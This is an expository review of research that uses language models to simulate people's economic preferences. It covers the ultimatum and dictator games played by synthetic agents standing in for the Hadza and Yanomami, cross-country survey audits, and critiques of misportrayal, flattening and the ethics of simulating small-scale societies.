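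The responders' answers do not fit this explanation well. Students refuse $2 out of $10 about half the time. All six agents refused it more often, from 58 percent for the Machiguenga to 92 percent for the Yanomami, so becoming more like students would not produce these rates. The agents' refusals also do not clearly track the field researchers' scores for market integration. The Hadza have the lowest score of the five and the Orma the highest, yet their agents refused low offers at similar rates (77 and 72 percent). These scores are old, though, and the profiles may describe a different situation. A researcher could test the idea by writing one profile from ethnographies of the 1990s and another from recent sources, then comparing the agents' refusals.

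The agents' refusals may come from GPT-3.5 itself, which refused nearly every offer up to half the stake even without a profile. The paper lists game results only for GPT-3.5, so it is unclear whether the same profiles would produce more humanlike answers with a newer model.

### The Yanomami prediction

The Yanomami agent's answers amount to a prediction because there were no field results to compare them with. González Bonorino and colleagues describe its play as a proposer as the closest of the six to the selfish *Homo economicus*. In January 2025 they said the same of its play as a dictator, but the revised paper keeps that description only in the appendix.

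A selfish dictator would agree to give nothing in all 100 runs of that proposal and refuse the other 1,000 proposals. The Yanomami agent agreed to give nothing only once, but it refused nearly everything else, so 998 of its 1,100 answers matched a selfish player's. A program that always answered "No" would match 1,000. The agent therefore looks selfish only if one ignores that it also refused, in 99 of 100 runs, to keep all the money.

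The other roles do not fit the description well either. As a proposer, the agent agreed to offer $1, the selfish choice, in only five runs, and $5 and $6 in 15 runs each. As a responder, it refused $1 in 97 runs, more than any of the others. González Bonorino and colleagues note that these refusals are inconsistent with *Homo economicus*.

The paper offers a speculative cultural explanation for the Yanomami agent's behaviour. Among the Yanomami, exchange creates lasting relationships and obligations, so they might think it wrong to divide money with someone they have no relationship with, or might not want the relationship that the game would create. On this account, they "reject everything". But as a responder, the agent accepted 338 of 1,100 offers, including more than half of those between $7 and $9. As a dictator, it said "No" almost every time, but so did the other five agents, whose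 behaviour an explanation specific to the Yanomami would not cover.

The result is at least specific enough to test. It implies that Yanomami responders would refuse 92 percent of $2 offers and would refuse the entire $10 more often than they accept it. But the Machiguenga and the Tsimané, who also combine small-scale farming with foraging in the Amazon, together refused one offer out of 91 in field experiments. Those data alone would suggest few refusals among the Yanomami, and a field experiment could show which prediction is more accurate.

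### The endowment effect

González Bonorino and colleagues present their endowment effect study as an example of how a researcher could prepare a field experiment. Earlier, Coren Apicella and colleagues had given Hadza participants either a lighter or a packet of biscuits and asked whether they wanted to swap it for the other. Nobody had run such a test with the Aché. When González Bonorino's team asked their Aché chatbot which foods it liked, it named palm pith and guava.

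In the conversation printed in full, the chatbot first says it would prefer the palm pith. The researcher gives it the guava and then offers to exchange the guava for palm pith. The chatbot declines, saying it is happy with the gift and will share it with family and friends. In another conversation, shown as a screenshot, it receives the palm pith and declines to swap it for guava.

The chatbot kept the guava after stating a preference for palm pith, which is consistent with the endowment effect. But it had just thanked the researcher at length for the fruit, so its refusal to trade seems like politeness. A single refusal is also weak evidence, because when items are assigned at random, about half of the owners should decline to trade even without an endowment effect. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to repeat the conversation many times, choose the first item at random, and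 check whether clearly fewer than half of the chatbots trade. The demonstration is more useful for suggesting items for a field test, since someone who knows the Aché could quickly say whether palm pith and guava are sensible choices.

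## Country personas tested against large human samples

The Machiguenga comparison uses 21 ultimatum offers from humans. When the model plays a member of a nation instead of a small society, researchers can compare its answers with national survey responses from tens of thousands of people. However, a national persona usually contains only a country's name and a few personal details, far less than a cultural profile.

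They also need a cultural difference that they can measure. A common choice is the gap between the average answers of two groups, divided by how much people within the groups differ:

d = (m_A − m_B) / s

Here m_A and m_B are the two averages and s is the standard deviation within the groups. Statisticians call the result Cohen's d. If trust averages 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 in one country and 4 in another, and the standard deviation is 2.5, then d is 0.4. A simulation should reproduce both the sign and the size of the gap. Researchers can use the sign to see which group is more trusting, and the size to help determine how many people a field study would need.

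A simulation can produce the correct d and still get the size of the gap wrong, because models' answers often vary very little. Simulated averages of 4.6 and 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 also give a d of 0.4, but the gap between them is only a tenth of the real one.

### Twelve questions about preferences

The Global Preference Survey measures its six preferences with twelve questions or short sequences of questions. For risk taking, people make five choices between a sure payment and a 50 percent chance of a larger sum. Each sure payment depends on the previous answer, so the choices narrow down the amount at which a person would switch and can sort people into 32 groups. People also rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The questions on patience work the same way, except that people choose between money today and a larger sum in twelve months.

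To measure how readily people return favours, the survey describes a stranger who goes to some expense to help them when they are lost, and asks whether they would give the stranger one of six presents at different prices. Three ratings measure people's willingness to punish unfair treatment, including unfair treatment of others. A single item measures trust by asking people to rate how well the statement "I assume that people have only the best intentions" describes them.

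Respondents to this survey don't play games or win money. Their answers do predict behaviour in experiments with real stakes, so a simulation that fails on the survey would probably do poorly in games too, but this evidence is indirect. Researchers could test simulations more directly against the public goods games with punishment that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran in 16 cities and published in 2008.

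### A virtual version of the survey

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated each of about 70,000 people who had taken the survey in 74 countries. The system prompt listed the person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skill, then stated that the model was taking a survey and should make its own choice. The prompt did not describe the country's way of life, so any cultural knowledge had to come from the model's training.

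The researchers sent each question separately, so the models had no access to their earlier answers. The persona and the question were written in the local language, across 42 languages, and sums of money were in local currency. Because the models often wrote long replies, another model extracted the chosen option from each one.

The audit lists eight models, but GPT-4o mini appears twice, once with local-language prompts and once with English ones. The others are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The researchers collected the answers between August 2024 and October 2025, so newer models might do better or worse.

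Three details of the procedure may have affected the results. The researchers used machine translation for almost every language, and its quality probably varied. They also simulated only people who had answered in their country's most common survey language, which leaves 288 of the 1,000 people surveyed in Rwanda and 316 of the 1,000 in South Africa in the merged data. In the first run, with GPT-4o mini, a programming error treated a rating of 0 as missing and repeated the question until the model gave a nonzero rating.

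### Scoring the differences

Chen and colleagues examined differences by gender, age, cognitive skill and 15 cultural dimensions. The dimensions come from well-known frameworks that score national cultures on traits such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. For each dimension, the researchers split the countries at the median and calculated d between the two halves for each preference, using first the human answers and then the simulated ones.

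They then counted a case as consistent if the human and simulated d both differed clearly from zero and had the same sign, or if neither differed clearly from zero, meaning that both 95 percent confidence intervals included zero. The consistency ratio is the share of consistent cases.

The audit compares patience in individualist countries with patience elsewhere. Where people show a clear difference, a model counts as consistent if it shows a clear difference in the same direction, even a much smaller one. As an invented example, suppose people in individualist countries are more patient, with a d of 0.30 (interval 0.28 to 0.32). A model with a d of 0.10 (0.08 to 0.12) would pass. A model with a d of −0.05 (−0.07 to −0.03) would fail because it makes the individualist countries less patient, and a model whose interval runs from −0.01 to 0.03 would fail because it shows no clear difference.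 In the audit, four of the eight runs passed this comparison.

Overall, 77.1 percent of the demographic cases were consistent (111 of 144), compared with 49.6 percent of the cultural ones (357 of 720). The next table breaks these totals down by preference. Its first results column shows how often the simulated answers of individuals within a country correlated positively with their real answers.

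| Preference | Positive correlation within countries | Demographic differences consistent | Cultural differences consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Patience | 97% | 100% | 58% |
| Altruism | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Punishing unfairness | 85% | 92% | 30% |
| Returning favours | 83% | 38% | 33% |
| Trust | 51% | 67% | 48% |

The 49.6 percent ratio should not be compared with a coin toss, because a model can also fail by showing no difference. The researchers therefore also counted how often the signs matched, regardless of the confidence intervals. Guessing would match the sign about half the time, while the models matched it in 57.9 percent of cultural cases and 78.5 percent of demographic ones. The models did contain some information about cultural differences, but it is hard to say how much because the 720 cases overlap heavily. They all use the same countries,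 and many of the cultural dimensions are related.

The contrast is sharpest for punishing unfairness, where the models reproduced nearly all the demographic differences but fewer than a third of the cultural ones. Of the six preferences, this is also the closest to refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game, where the synthetic cultural agents differed most from the field data.

Even when a simulated effect had the right sign, it was often the wrong size. With other factors held constant, women in the survey scored 0.10 points higher than men on the altruism index. In the simulations, the gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.45 points, and in seven of the eight runs it was more than twice the gap in the survey.

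### Why trust went wrong

Averaged across models, the simulated answers about trust correlated positively with the real ones in only about half of the countries, which is what guessing would produce. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had a positive correlation in 63 of the 74 countries, while GPT-4o had one in only 16, fewer than chance would explain.

The likely reason is how the models treat cognitive skill. In the survey, people who rate their mathematical skills higher are slightly more trusting. GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced this, but GPT-4o, both Gemini models, and GPT-4o mini with English prompts made skilled respondents less trusting. In those four runs, trust also correlated negatively in most countries. The models may have associated agreeing with the statement about people's best intentions with naivety, and so made skilled respondents more likely to reject it.

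### How much the country contributes

A prompt that includes both age and country can produce accurate answers for reasons that have nothing to do with culture. If young people take more risks almost everywhere, a model that knows this will do fairly well in every country, even if it ignores the country's name. To separate the two influences, Chen and colleagues fitted the following equation for each model and preference:

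real answer = a + b × simulated answer + controls

The coefficient b is how much higher a person scores, on average, when their simulated counterpart scores one point higher. The table gives the average b over the eight runs, first for all six preferences together and then for three of them.

| Controls | All six | Risk taking | Patience | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.090 | 0.213 | 0.071 | 0.030 |
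| Country | 0.092 | 0.208 | 0.091 | 0.003 |
| Gender, age and skill | 0.020 | 0.028 | −0.021 | 0.034 |
| All of these | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

Controlling for country means comparing people only with others from the same country. This barely changed the average coefficient, so the link between simulated and real answers did not depend on differences between countries. Controlling for gender, age and skill means comparing similar people in different countries, such as 40-year-old women with average skills in Mexico and Japan. A useful country persona should predict how their answers differ, but the coefficient fell by 78 percent, and for patience it became slightly negative.

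The last row is less informative than it looks. A model cannot distinguish between two people whose prompts are identical, so little association can remain once the regression controls for almost everything in the prompt. Even without controls, the coefficient had to be modest, because most of the variation in these preferences is between people in the same country, and the prompts included only a few facts about each person.

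Trust is the exception. Its coefficient was small and nearly disappeared when the researchers controlled for country, so the little that the models got right about trust was how it differs between countries.

### National averages

In the audit, agreement was worse for countries than for individuals. This matters to researchers who want to compare peoples and may not care whether the model can predict individuals. Errors about individuals can cancel out, so an average over 1,000 simulated Mexicans could have been accurate even if each one was a poor match.

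To check this, they repeated published analyses of the Global Preference Survey with the simulated data. A result counted as reproduced if it had the same sign as the original and was statistically significant at the 10 percent level. Of 18 findings about individuals, the models reproduced between 9 and 14. Of 35 findings about countries, GPT-4o reproduced 13, the most of any model, and GPT-4o mini with local-language prompts reproduced one. The table gives some of the correlations across countries.

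| Correlation across countries | Survey | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Range of all eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience and national income per person | 0.63 | −0.29 | 0.29 | −0.29 to 0.29 |
| Patience and individualism | 0.67 | −0.28 | 0.27 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Trust and distance from the equator | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.52 | −0.52 to 0.12 |
| Punishing unfairness and armed conflict | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.20 |
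| Altruism and strong family ties | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.07 to 0.57 |

People in richer countries tend to be much more patient. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed this relationship, and no run made it nearly as strong as it is in the human data. The models did best on altruism, which is higher in countries with strong family ties. Six of the eight runs reproduced this finding, but they usually exaggerated it.

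Random noise does not explain the mismatch. When the researchers split each country's respondents into two random halves, the national averages from the halves correlated at about 0.98 for people and 0.99 for the models. The models' averages were so stable that more simulated respondents would not have brought them closer to the survey.

The two runs of GPT-4o mini allow a rough comparison between English and local-language prompts. The model reproduced seven of the country findings with English prompts and one with local-language prompts. For trust within countries, it did worse with English prompts. The programming error affected only the local-language run, so language may not fully explain these differences.

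*Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier work on synthetic cultural agents, also uses the Global Preference Survey as a benchmark. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions from the World Values Survey with a country named in its prompt. The resulting ranking of 16 countries was compared with the ranking in the Global Preference Survey. The correlation was −0.07 for trust, close to zero for risk taking and returning favours, −0.23 for altruism and 0.34 for punishing unfairness. With only 16 countries, the confidence intervals are very wide (for trust, −0.55 to 0.45), so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

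They proposed using the human data to train the model instead of naming the country in the prompt. They started with 658 everyday scenarios, each with two possible responses, such as a more trusting and a less trusting one. They marked the more trusting response as better for countries that scored zero or above on trust in the Global Preference Survey, and the less trusting response as better for countries that scored below zero. They did the same for the other preferences, then trained a separate version of the model for each country to favour the marked responses.

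These versions then answered the trust questions from the World Values Survey without any mention of a country. Their ranking of the 16 countries correlated at 0.74 with the Global Preference Survey and placed every country with a positive trust score above every country with a negative one. But the researchers had built this information into the versions. The ranking correlated at only 0.32 with real people's answers to the same World Values Survey questions, and the interval included zero.

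Part of the problem is that people's answers to the two surveys correlated at only 0.39 across these 16 countries. A simulation of trust can therefore agree with one large survey and disagree with another, and Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues treat matching the training scores and matching people as separate achievements. The method also ignores how far a country's scores are from zero. Mexico and Russia score below zero on all six preferences, so the method gives them the same labels and cannot distinguish them.

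### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee et al., 2025) measured the size of national differences more directly, using data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B predicted each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They were given a profile of the person that included their country and drew on 46 survey items about subjects such as income, health, religion and political trust.

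The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. An ordinary regression, fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest, was off by 1.37 points. The regression had the advantage of learning from real answers to the question, which the models did not see. Its error indicates how well the profiles can be used to predict a person's answer when survey data from the population is already available.

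The researchers then estimated how much each country's average differed from that of the United States after accounting for personal circumstances:

satisfaction = personal circumstances + country effect + remainder

Among people, the country effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0. For the models, they mostly fell between −0.5 and +0.5, and for Llama between −0.2 and +0.2. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are considerably more satisfied than Americans in similar circumstances, but the models' effects for these countries were near or below zero. Their effects for Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which have the lowest scores, were only slightly below the average.

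A researcher who used these models to plan a survey would conclude that nationality hardly matters once income and health are known. The synthetic cultural agents also understated the differences between peoples when they played as proposers in the ultimatum game.

All four models also predicted nearly the same relationship between income and satisfaction in less developed and highly developed countries. Satisfaction actually rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, and the predicted slope was too shallow for them and too steep for highly developed ones.

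### Lotteries in four cities

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who had chosen between lotteries in earlier surveys. The surveys covered 64 people in Sydney, 101 in Dhaka, 997 in Hong Kong and 145 in Nanjing. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini received each person's age, gender, education, income and city, then faced the same nine or ten choices.

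In one of the Sydney choices, people could take 8 for certain or accept an even chance of 0.5 or 20. The gamble is worth 10.25 on average, but a cautious person may still prefer the 8. To measure such caution, the researchers used a standard formula for the value of an amount x:

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

The number r measures risk aversion. At r = 0, a person cares only about the average payoff and takes the gamble. At r = 0.5, the gamble has an average value of about 5.2 and the sure payment of 8 has a value of 5.7, so the person takes the sure payment. Researchers can estimate the r that best fits a group from a series of such choices.

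Both models were more risk-averse than the people they simulated, and o1-mini came closer to them than GPT-4o did. Translating the prompt into Chinese for Hong Kong and Nanjing moved the answers further from the human ones. Kwok and colleagues had also found that addressing simulated people in their country's language made the simulation worse.

A model that is too cautious everywhere could still put the cities in the right order. But these data are poorly suited to testing cultural differences. The Dhaka sample consisted entirely of men without a university degree, mostly taxi drivers, while 86 percent of the Nanjing sample had a degree. The lotteries also differed, since one option was a sure payment in Sydney and Hong Kong, while both options usually involved risk in Dhaka and Nanjing. Any difference between the cities could come from the sample, the task or culture.

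### A better fit in richer countries

In the audit, simulated and real answers agreed more closely in richer countries. The effect was statistically clear but small. Ten times the income per person was associated with a correlation between simulated and real answers only about 0.02 higher, and an average absolute error about 0.12 points lower on the preference index. A measure of digital infrastructure showed the same pattern. Population and the number of internet users made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that models simulate a country's people better when more of them are online.

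Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found smaller errors in countries with higher incomes, more development and wider internet access. Atari and colleagues had found in *Which Humans?* that a GPT model's values were closest to those of people in rich countries. *Beyond WEIRD* (Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with survey respondents in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The simulated answers were reasonably similar to the human ones on average in all three countries, but the correlations tended to be weaker in the two Gulf states. The simulated respondents were also more positive than real people in all three countries.

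Together, these studies make it fairly likely that country personas work better for rich countries, but they do not show why. The obvious explanation is that training text describes life in rich countries more often and more accurately. In the audit, machine translation may also have been worse for the languages of poorer countries. And if people in some countries answer surveys less consistently, even a perfect simulation would correlate less with their answers. Whatever the reason, the pattern is discouraging for work on small societies, which differ more from the well-documented rich countries than any of the nations in these surveys do.

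### Where country personas did well

Country personas have done better with political and social attitudes than with economic preferences. In the 15-country persuasion study by Kwok and colleagues, naming the country helped GPT-3.5 reproduce the direction of national differences. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites a similar result from the European Social Survey, which asks random samples of people in European countries about subjects such as immigration, religion and trust. Adding the country's name raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, although the result varied considerably between questions and predictions for individuals remained poor.

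Suchecki and Florès used the same survey to find out which parts of a persona models rely on. They built personas for 14,000 people, 500 from each of 28 countries, using 31 facts about each person, including country and answers to questions about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini answered 15 questions about attitudes.

In the human answers, country, personal circumstances and values contributed roughly equally to what the researchers could predict, with values accounting for 37 percent. In the simulated answers, the share of values rose to 53 percent for Gemini and 70 percent for GPT-5 mini, and most of that increase came from a fall in country's share. The simulated answers tended to follow the fact in the persona that most resembled the question, such as concern for nature when the question was about climate change. If models generally use personas this way, a country's name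 may have the most influence when the prompt contains little else. A longer profile could then weaken that influence, unless it describes what makes the country different.

Even the small model that Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues tested had some success when the prompt named a country. Its ranking of the 16 countries by satisfaction with household finances correlated at 0.70 with people's answers. National wealth may explain much of this, since ranking the countries by wealth would produce a plausible order. Li and Ji (2026) simulated participants in a 62-country experiment with 11 climate interventions, and three models reproduced the observed patterns in beliefs about climate change. Newspapers and published polls often report how nations differ in wealth or in their views on climate and immigration, but much less often how readily people in Ghana or Peru would pay to punish a stranger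 who treated them unfairly.

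## Whose account of a people the model repeats

González Bonorino and colleagues wrote their profiles from sources such as Wikipedia and National Geographic, which they acknowledge are "written mostly by WEIRD people". These sources mainly describe the Hadza as outsiders see them. The Hadza may describe themselves differently, and either description may differ from how they act.

Marlowe, who ran the Hadza games, gives an example of people acting against their own stated plans. The Hadza try to keep neighbouring farmers and herders out of their area, but as soon as they agree to do so, some of them go to trade with those neighbours or beg from them. Someone who only heard them discuss it would expect the Hadza to act together.

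At other times, they describe themselves accurately. When Marlowe asked what they would do about someone lazy or stingy, the most common answer was that they would move away. This fits the results of another game, in which a third player could pay to punish an ungenerous dictator. Only 27 percent of third players said they would punish someone who gave nothing.

Encyclopedia and magazine pages may quote members of a people or report what researchers observed, but their writers choose what will interest readers. The conservation charity's page, for example, introduces the Hadza as "known for shunning material possessions", and one snippet the search agent found on the Yanomami describes their diet as low in fat and salt. Both statements may be true, but we can't infer from either how anyone would divide a day's wages with an unnamed partner.

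### Equal shares without generosity

In the published examples, the Hadza agent refuses both to offer $6 and to accept it, citing egalitarianism or equality each time. Marlowe reports that when real Hadza hunters bring medium-sized or large game into camp, each household gets a fairly equal portion. Yet in dictator games, the Hadza most often gave a tenth of the money in 1998 and nothing in 2002. Marlowe (2004), in *What Explains Hadza Food Sharing?*, points out that most research on food sharing had measured only who gave food to whom, although the theories were about why people give.

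Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, tested one possible reason, a preference for equality. According to Washington State University, 117 Hadza adults in 11 camps started with more or fewer tokens than another person in their camp, and each token was worth a banana chip. They could anonymously give tokens away or take some from the other person. Of those who started with more, 41 percent gave some away and 30 percent took more. Of those who started with less, 59 percent took tokens, often more than they needed to make the shares equal.

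Players ended up with fairly equal shares only when the one with less could take from the one with more. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, one of the researchers, told Baylor University that this mirrors daily life, in which those who have more face demands for a share from people who have little. Anthropologists call this demand sharing. It can produce equal shares even if nobody is keen to give. The recipient in a dictator game cannot demand anything, so one would expect small gifts.

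The word "egalitarian" therefore accurately describes how meat ends up divided, but it is misleading when a model applies it to cash as if it named a motive. Stibbard-Hawkes also says that the Hadza expect people to share hunted meat but have very different ideas about cash and grain, so even their stated norm may not require a player in a dictator game to give away money.

In a footnote, González Bonorino and colleagues describe a similar explanation called "tolerated theft", a 1984 idea that people hold on to what they have while feeling entitled to a share of what others have. This would explain why the Hadza both make and refuse low offers. The agent's two printed explanations mention only equality and fairness.

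A profile could say that the Hadza hand over meat because others ask for it, and hide food when they can. An agent with that profile might give less in a dictator game. But if researchers add this description only after seeing the field results, they have given the model part of the result it is supposed to predict.

Changing the stated values might also have little effect, because the agents can cite admirable values for almost any choice. The Tsimané agent refuses to offer $6 after mentioning cooperation and "community well-being". When asked whether it would accept $6, it agrees because the larger share "benefits me".

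### Answering like an outsider

The agents often sound like someone introducing a people to visitors. When the researcher offers the Aché chatbot fruit, it says, "As an Aché, I believe in sharing and generosity," and adds that palm pith reminds it of "our traditional way of life".

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, offer an explanation for answers like these. Online text rarely identifies its author's background. Members of a group often have no reason to mention their own group, so a text that names it may well be by an outsider. A prompt that names the group may therefore lead the model to draw on what outsiders write about its members instead of what members write themselves. Wang and colleagues call the result misportrayal.

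To test this, they asked 3,200 participants in the United States open-ended questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society or what the participant thinks about immigration. Members of a group answered for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were told to "speak from the perspective of" a member of one of 16 groups and answered each question 100 times.

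The researchers used an embedding model to check whether the models' answers were closer in meaning to the nearest answer from a member or the nearest from an outsider. They also used five other similarity measures. Applying all six to each of four models gave 24 comparisons per question for each group.

When asked what it is like to belong to their group, White personas were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons, personas with impaired vision in 18, and non-binary personas in 16. On two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons per group, non-binary personas were closer to outsiders in 32, personas with impaired vision in 27, and White personas in 15. This effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive or rewrote text more positively.

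When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which shows what misportrayal can look like. A sighted writer might think of that first, but someone with impaired vision might just give an opinion on immigration.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders discuss more often than members do, which probably include the Hadza. But the study covered only groups in the United States and used models from 2023. The difference between members' and outsiders' answers was also often not statistically significant, so a model's answers can be closer to outsiders' answers without being far from members'.

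Researchers could run a similar test on the synthetic cultural agents by asking Hadza players to divide ten dollars and asking American students to guess what the Hadza would do. If the agent's answers were closer to the students' guesses than to the Hadza players' choices, its generous offers would look like an outsider's idea of an egalitarian people.

### One kind of person per group

Wang and colleagues also found flattening, in which a model makes the members of a group look more alike than they are. On nearly all of their measures, all four models gave less varied answers than people did. The researchers sorted the answers to a question into five categories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only about three of them in 100 answers.

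For example, the models repeatedly described being non-binary as a struggle to get others to use the right pronouns. The human participants' answers varied more. One participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about who "qualifies" as non-binary in other people's eyes.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way developers train language models. Training penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next, which they argue rewards common answers over rare ones. This explanation is incomplete. Suppose 70 percent of texts continue with "yes" and 30 percent with "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of p. The average penalty is

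L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.7 the penalty is about 0.61, and at p = 0.99 it is about 1.39. The penalty is lowest when the model reproduces the actual mix, so this kind of training does not by itself favour uniform answers. But the mix of texts may be narrower than the mix of people, and later training can narrow the answers further. Wang and colleagues suggest that this later training explains why the two GPT models gave especially uniform answers. It probably doesn't explain everything, since a model trained on data without moralising answers also gave less varied answers than people did.

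One remedy they tested for misportrayal was replacing labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because online text appears with its author's name more often than with the author's race. This often brought the answers of Black personas closer to those of Black participants, though not for Black men with Llama 2. It helped less with White personas. A Hadza name would probably help little, because there is so little online text by Hadza authors for the model to learn from.

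To counter flattening, the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4, the answers became nonsensical and contained as many unusual words as people's answers, but they were still less varied by the other measures.

Researchers sometimes want only a wide range of ideas, such as what could go wrong with a new app. For such tasks, Wang and colleagues compared demographic labels with other kinds of persona, including astrological signs, personality types and short invented biographies. The biographies gave the widest range with three of the four models, and all four could reach their widest range without labels for race, gender, age or disability. An economist checking a dictator game for confusing instructions could therefore use varied invented players without attributing their mistakes to any real people.

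### A people outside time

Essentialism means treating a group as if its members all shared a fixed nature that explains what they do. A prompt that begins "You are a member of a tribe with the following characteristics" encourages this, because the model has little else to base its decisions on. In *Writing Against Culture* (1991), the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod criticised her own discipline for a similar habit. She argued that general statements about "a culture" make people seem more alike and less changeable than they are, and urged anthropologists to write about particular people and their circumstances.

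González Bonorino and colleagues justify studying small-scale societies by saying that these societies "more closely represent our evolutionary past", which is open to another old criticism. In *Time and the Other* (1983), Johannes Fabian objected that anthropologists wrote about people they had met in the present as though those people lived in an earlier age. The Hadza have as long a history as any other people. Cattle herders now walk through some of their camps, and Baylor University reports that Hadza with more exposure to markets and farming were slightly more accepting of unequal outcomes.

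Stibbard-Hawkes says that popular books often turn hunter-gatherers into inhabitants of an "Edenic garden". In PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, he says that forager sharing leads to more equal outcomes than many market societies achieve, but that foragers are no more or less generous than anyone else. *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, an earlier review by Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), covered many such societies and found some form of inequality in even the most egalitarian ones, according to Baylor.

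González Bonorino and colleagues hope to see how an agent's behaviour changes as researchers update its profile to describe more contact with markets. But updating the profile does not change the associations the model learned in training. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) call this problem "value lock-in", meaning that the model stays the same when people's attitudes change after its training.

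### Which Yanomami?

Outsiders have disagreed about the Yanomami for more than half a century. Napoleon Chagnon's *Yanomamö: The Fierce People* (1968), for years a standard textbook, describes villages in chronic warfare. In 1988, Chagnon reported in *Science* that men who had taken part in a killing had more wives and children than other men. Critics disputed both the analysis and the picture of the Yanomami as a violent people. R. Brian Ferguson, in *Yanomami Warfare* (1995), linked much of the fighting to competition for steel tools and other Western goods. Brazilian anthropologists protested that press stories about Yanomami violence were helping those who wanted to break up Yanomami land.

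González Bonorino and colleagues give a very different impression in their paper on synthetic agents. Their one-line description says the Yanomami "value cooperation and equitable distribution of resources", and the only source they cite for this is the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Yet they liken the agent's play as a proposer to that of the selfish *Homo economicus*, which one would not expect of a people described this way.

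A web search could lead to a profile based on Chagnon, his critics or both. Researchers could write one profile from Chagnon's account and another from his critics', then have both agents play the ultimatum game. If the agent with the Chagnon profile refused many more offers, the results for "the Yanomami" would depend on whose account the search engine ranked higher. If the two agents played alike, the dispute would not matter for this game, and the high refusal rate would need another explanation.

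The Yanomami have also described themselves. In *The Falling Sky*, which appeared in English in 2013, the shaman Davi Kopenawa criticises white people's attachment to merchandise. A profile based on the book would include a Yanomami view of exchange, but it would be the view of one prominent spokesman, recorded and edited by the anthropologist Bruce Albert, and other Yanomami might divide ten dollars differently.

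### Is simulation the more ethical choice?

González Bonorino and colleagues present their method as an ethical one. In the late-2025 revision, they write that it allows exploratory research on unstudied peoples "without subjecting populations to intrusive protocols or disrupting their way of life". The January version has the same passage about unstudied peoples but without this claim. The argument behind it seems to be:

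1. Experiments intrude on remote peoples.
2. A simulation can provide some of the same knowledge without intruding.
3. The simulation does not wrong those peoples in some other way.
4. Researchers should therefore prefer the simulation where it can do the job.

Marlowe's experiment was only a mild imposition on its players. They sat in a Land Rover with covered windows, because the camps had no buildings to give them privacy, and played with coins worth about a day's wage. Many left with money, which they would not have received if a model had replaced them. The case for simulation is stronger when a study could distress or endanger people.

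A simulation spares a people nothing if no researchers would have visited them anyway. Otherwise, its effect depends on whether it complements or replaces field research. González Bonorino and colleagues want it to complement field research, and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) supports the same role. In that case, the Hadza still take part in the experiment, and the simulation spares them only the pilot study or a badly designed first version. If the simulation replaces the experiment, the Hadza are left alone, but the agents' poor match with the field data suggests that researchers may learn little about them.

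Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals and products for replacing human participants with AI. Proponents promised greater speed or scale in 14 cases, lower costs in eight, more diverse data in eight, and protection of people from harm in six. Agnew and colleagues argue that the practical failings of current models undermine the first three benefits. They concede that simulation can still protect people from harm, because even an inaccurate model exposes no participant to a risky experiment.

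Agnew and colleagues' main objections, including one about power, would apply even to a perfect model. A human participant can decline to take part, withhold information, complain or report a researcher to the authorities. A simulated participant does none of this on behalf of the people it stands for. Agnew and colleagues regard real inclusion as giving people influence over research, and replacing participants with a model removes the little influence they had.

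Many field experiments also do badly by that standard. Participants rarely choose the question or check the analysis. But they can refuse to play, and they can tell the researcher something unexpected, as the Machiguenga did when they said it was just bad luck not to be the proposer. Economists began running games in small-scale societies partly because they had studied so few people outside rich countries. If they simulate those societies instead, they can publish more results about the Hadza without involving any more Hadza people.

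A study can also harm people who took no part in it. González Bonorino and colleagues usually make clear that they mean synthetic agents, but in places they write that "the Yanomami exhibit high rejection rates", as if Yanomami people had played. A newspaper could easily repeat this as a fact about the Yanomami, who would have had no chance to correct it before publication. The dispute over Chagnon's work shows that such claims can have political consequences.

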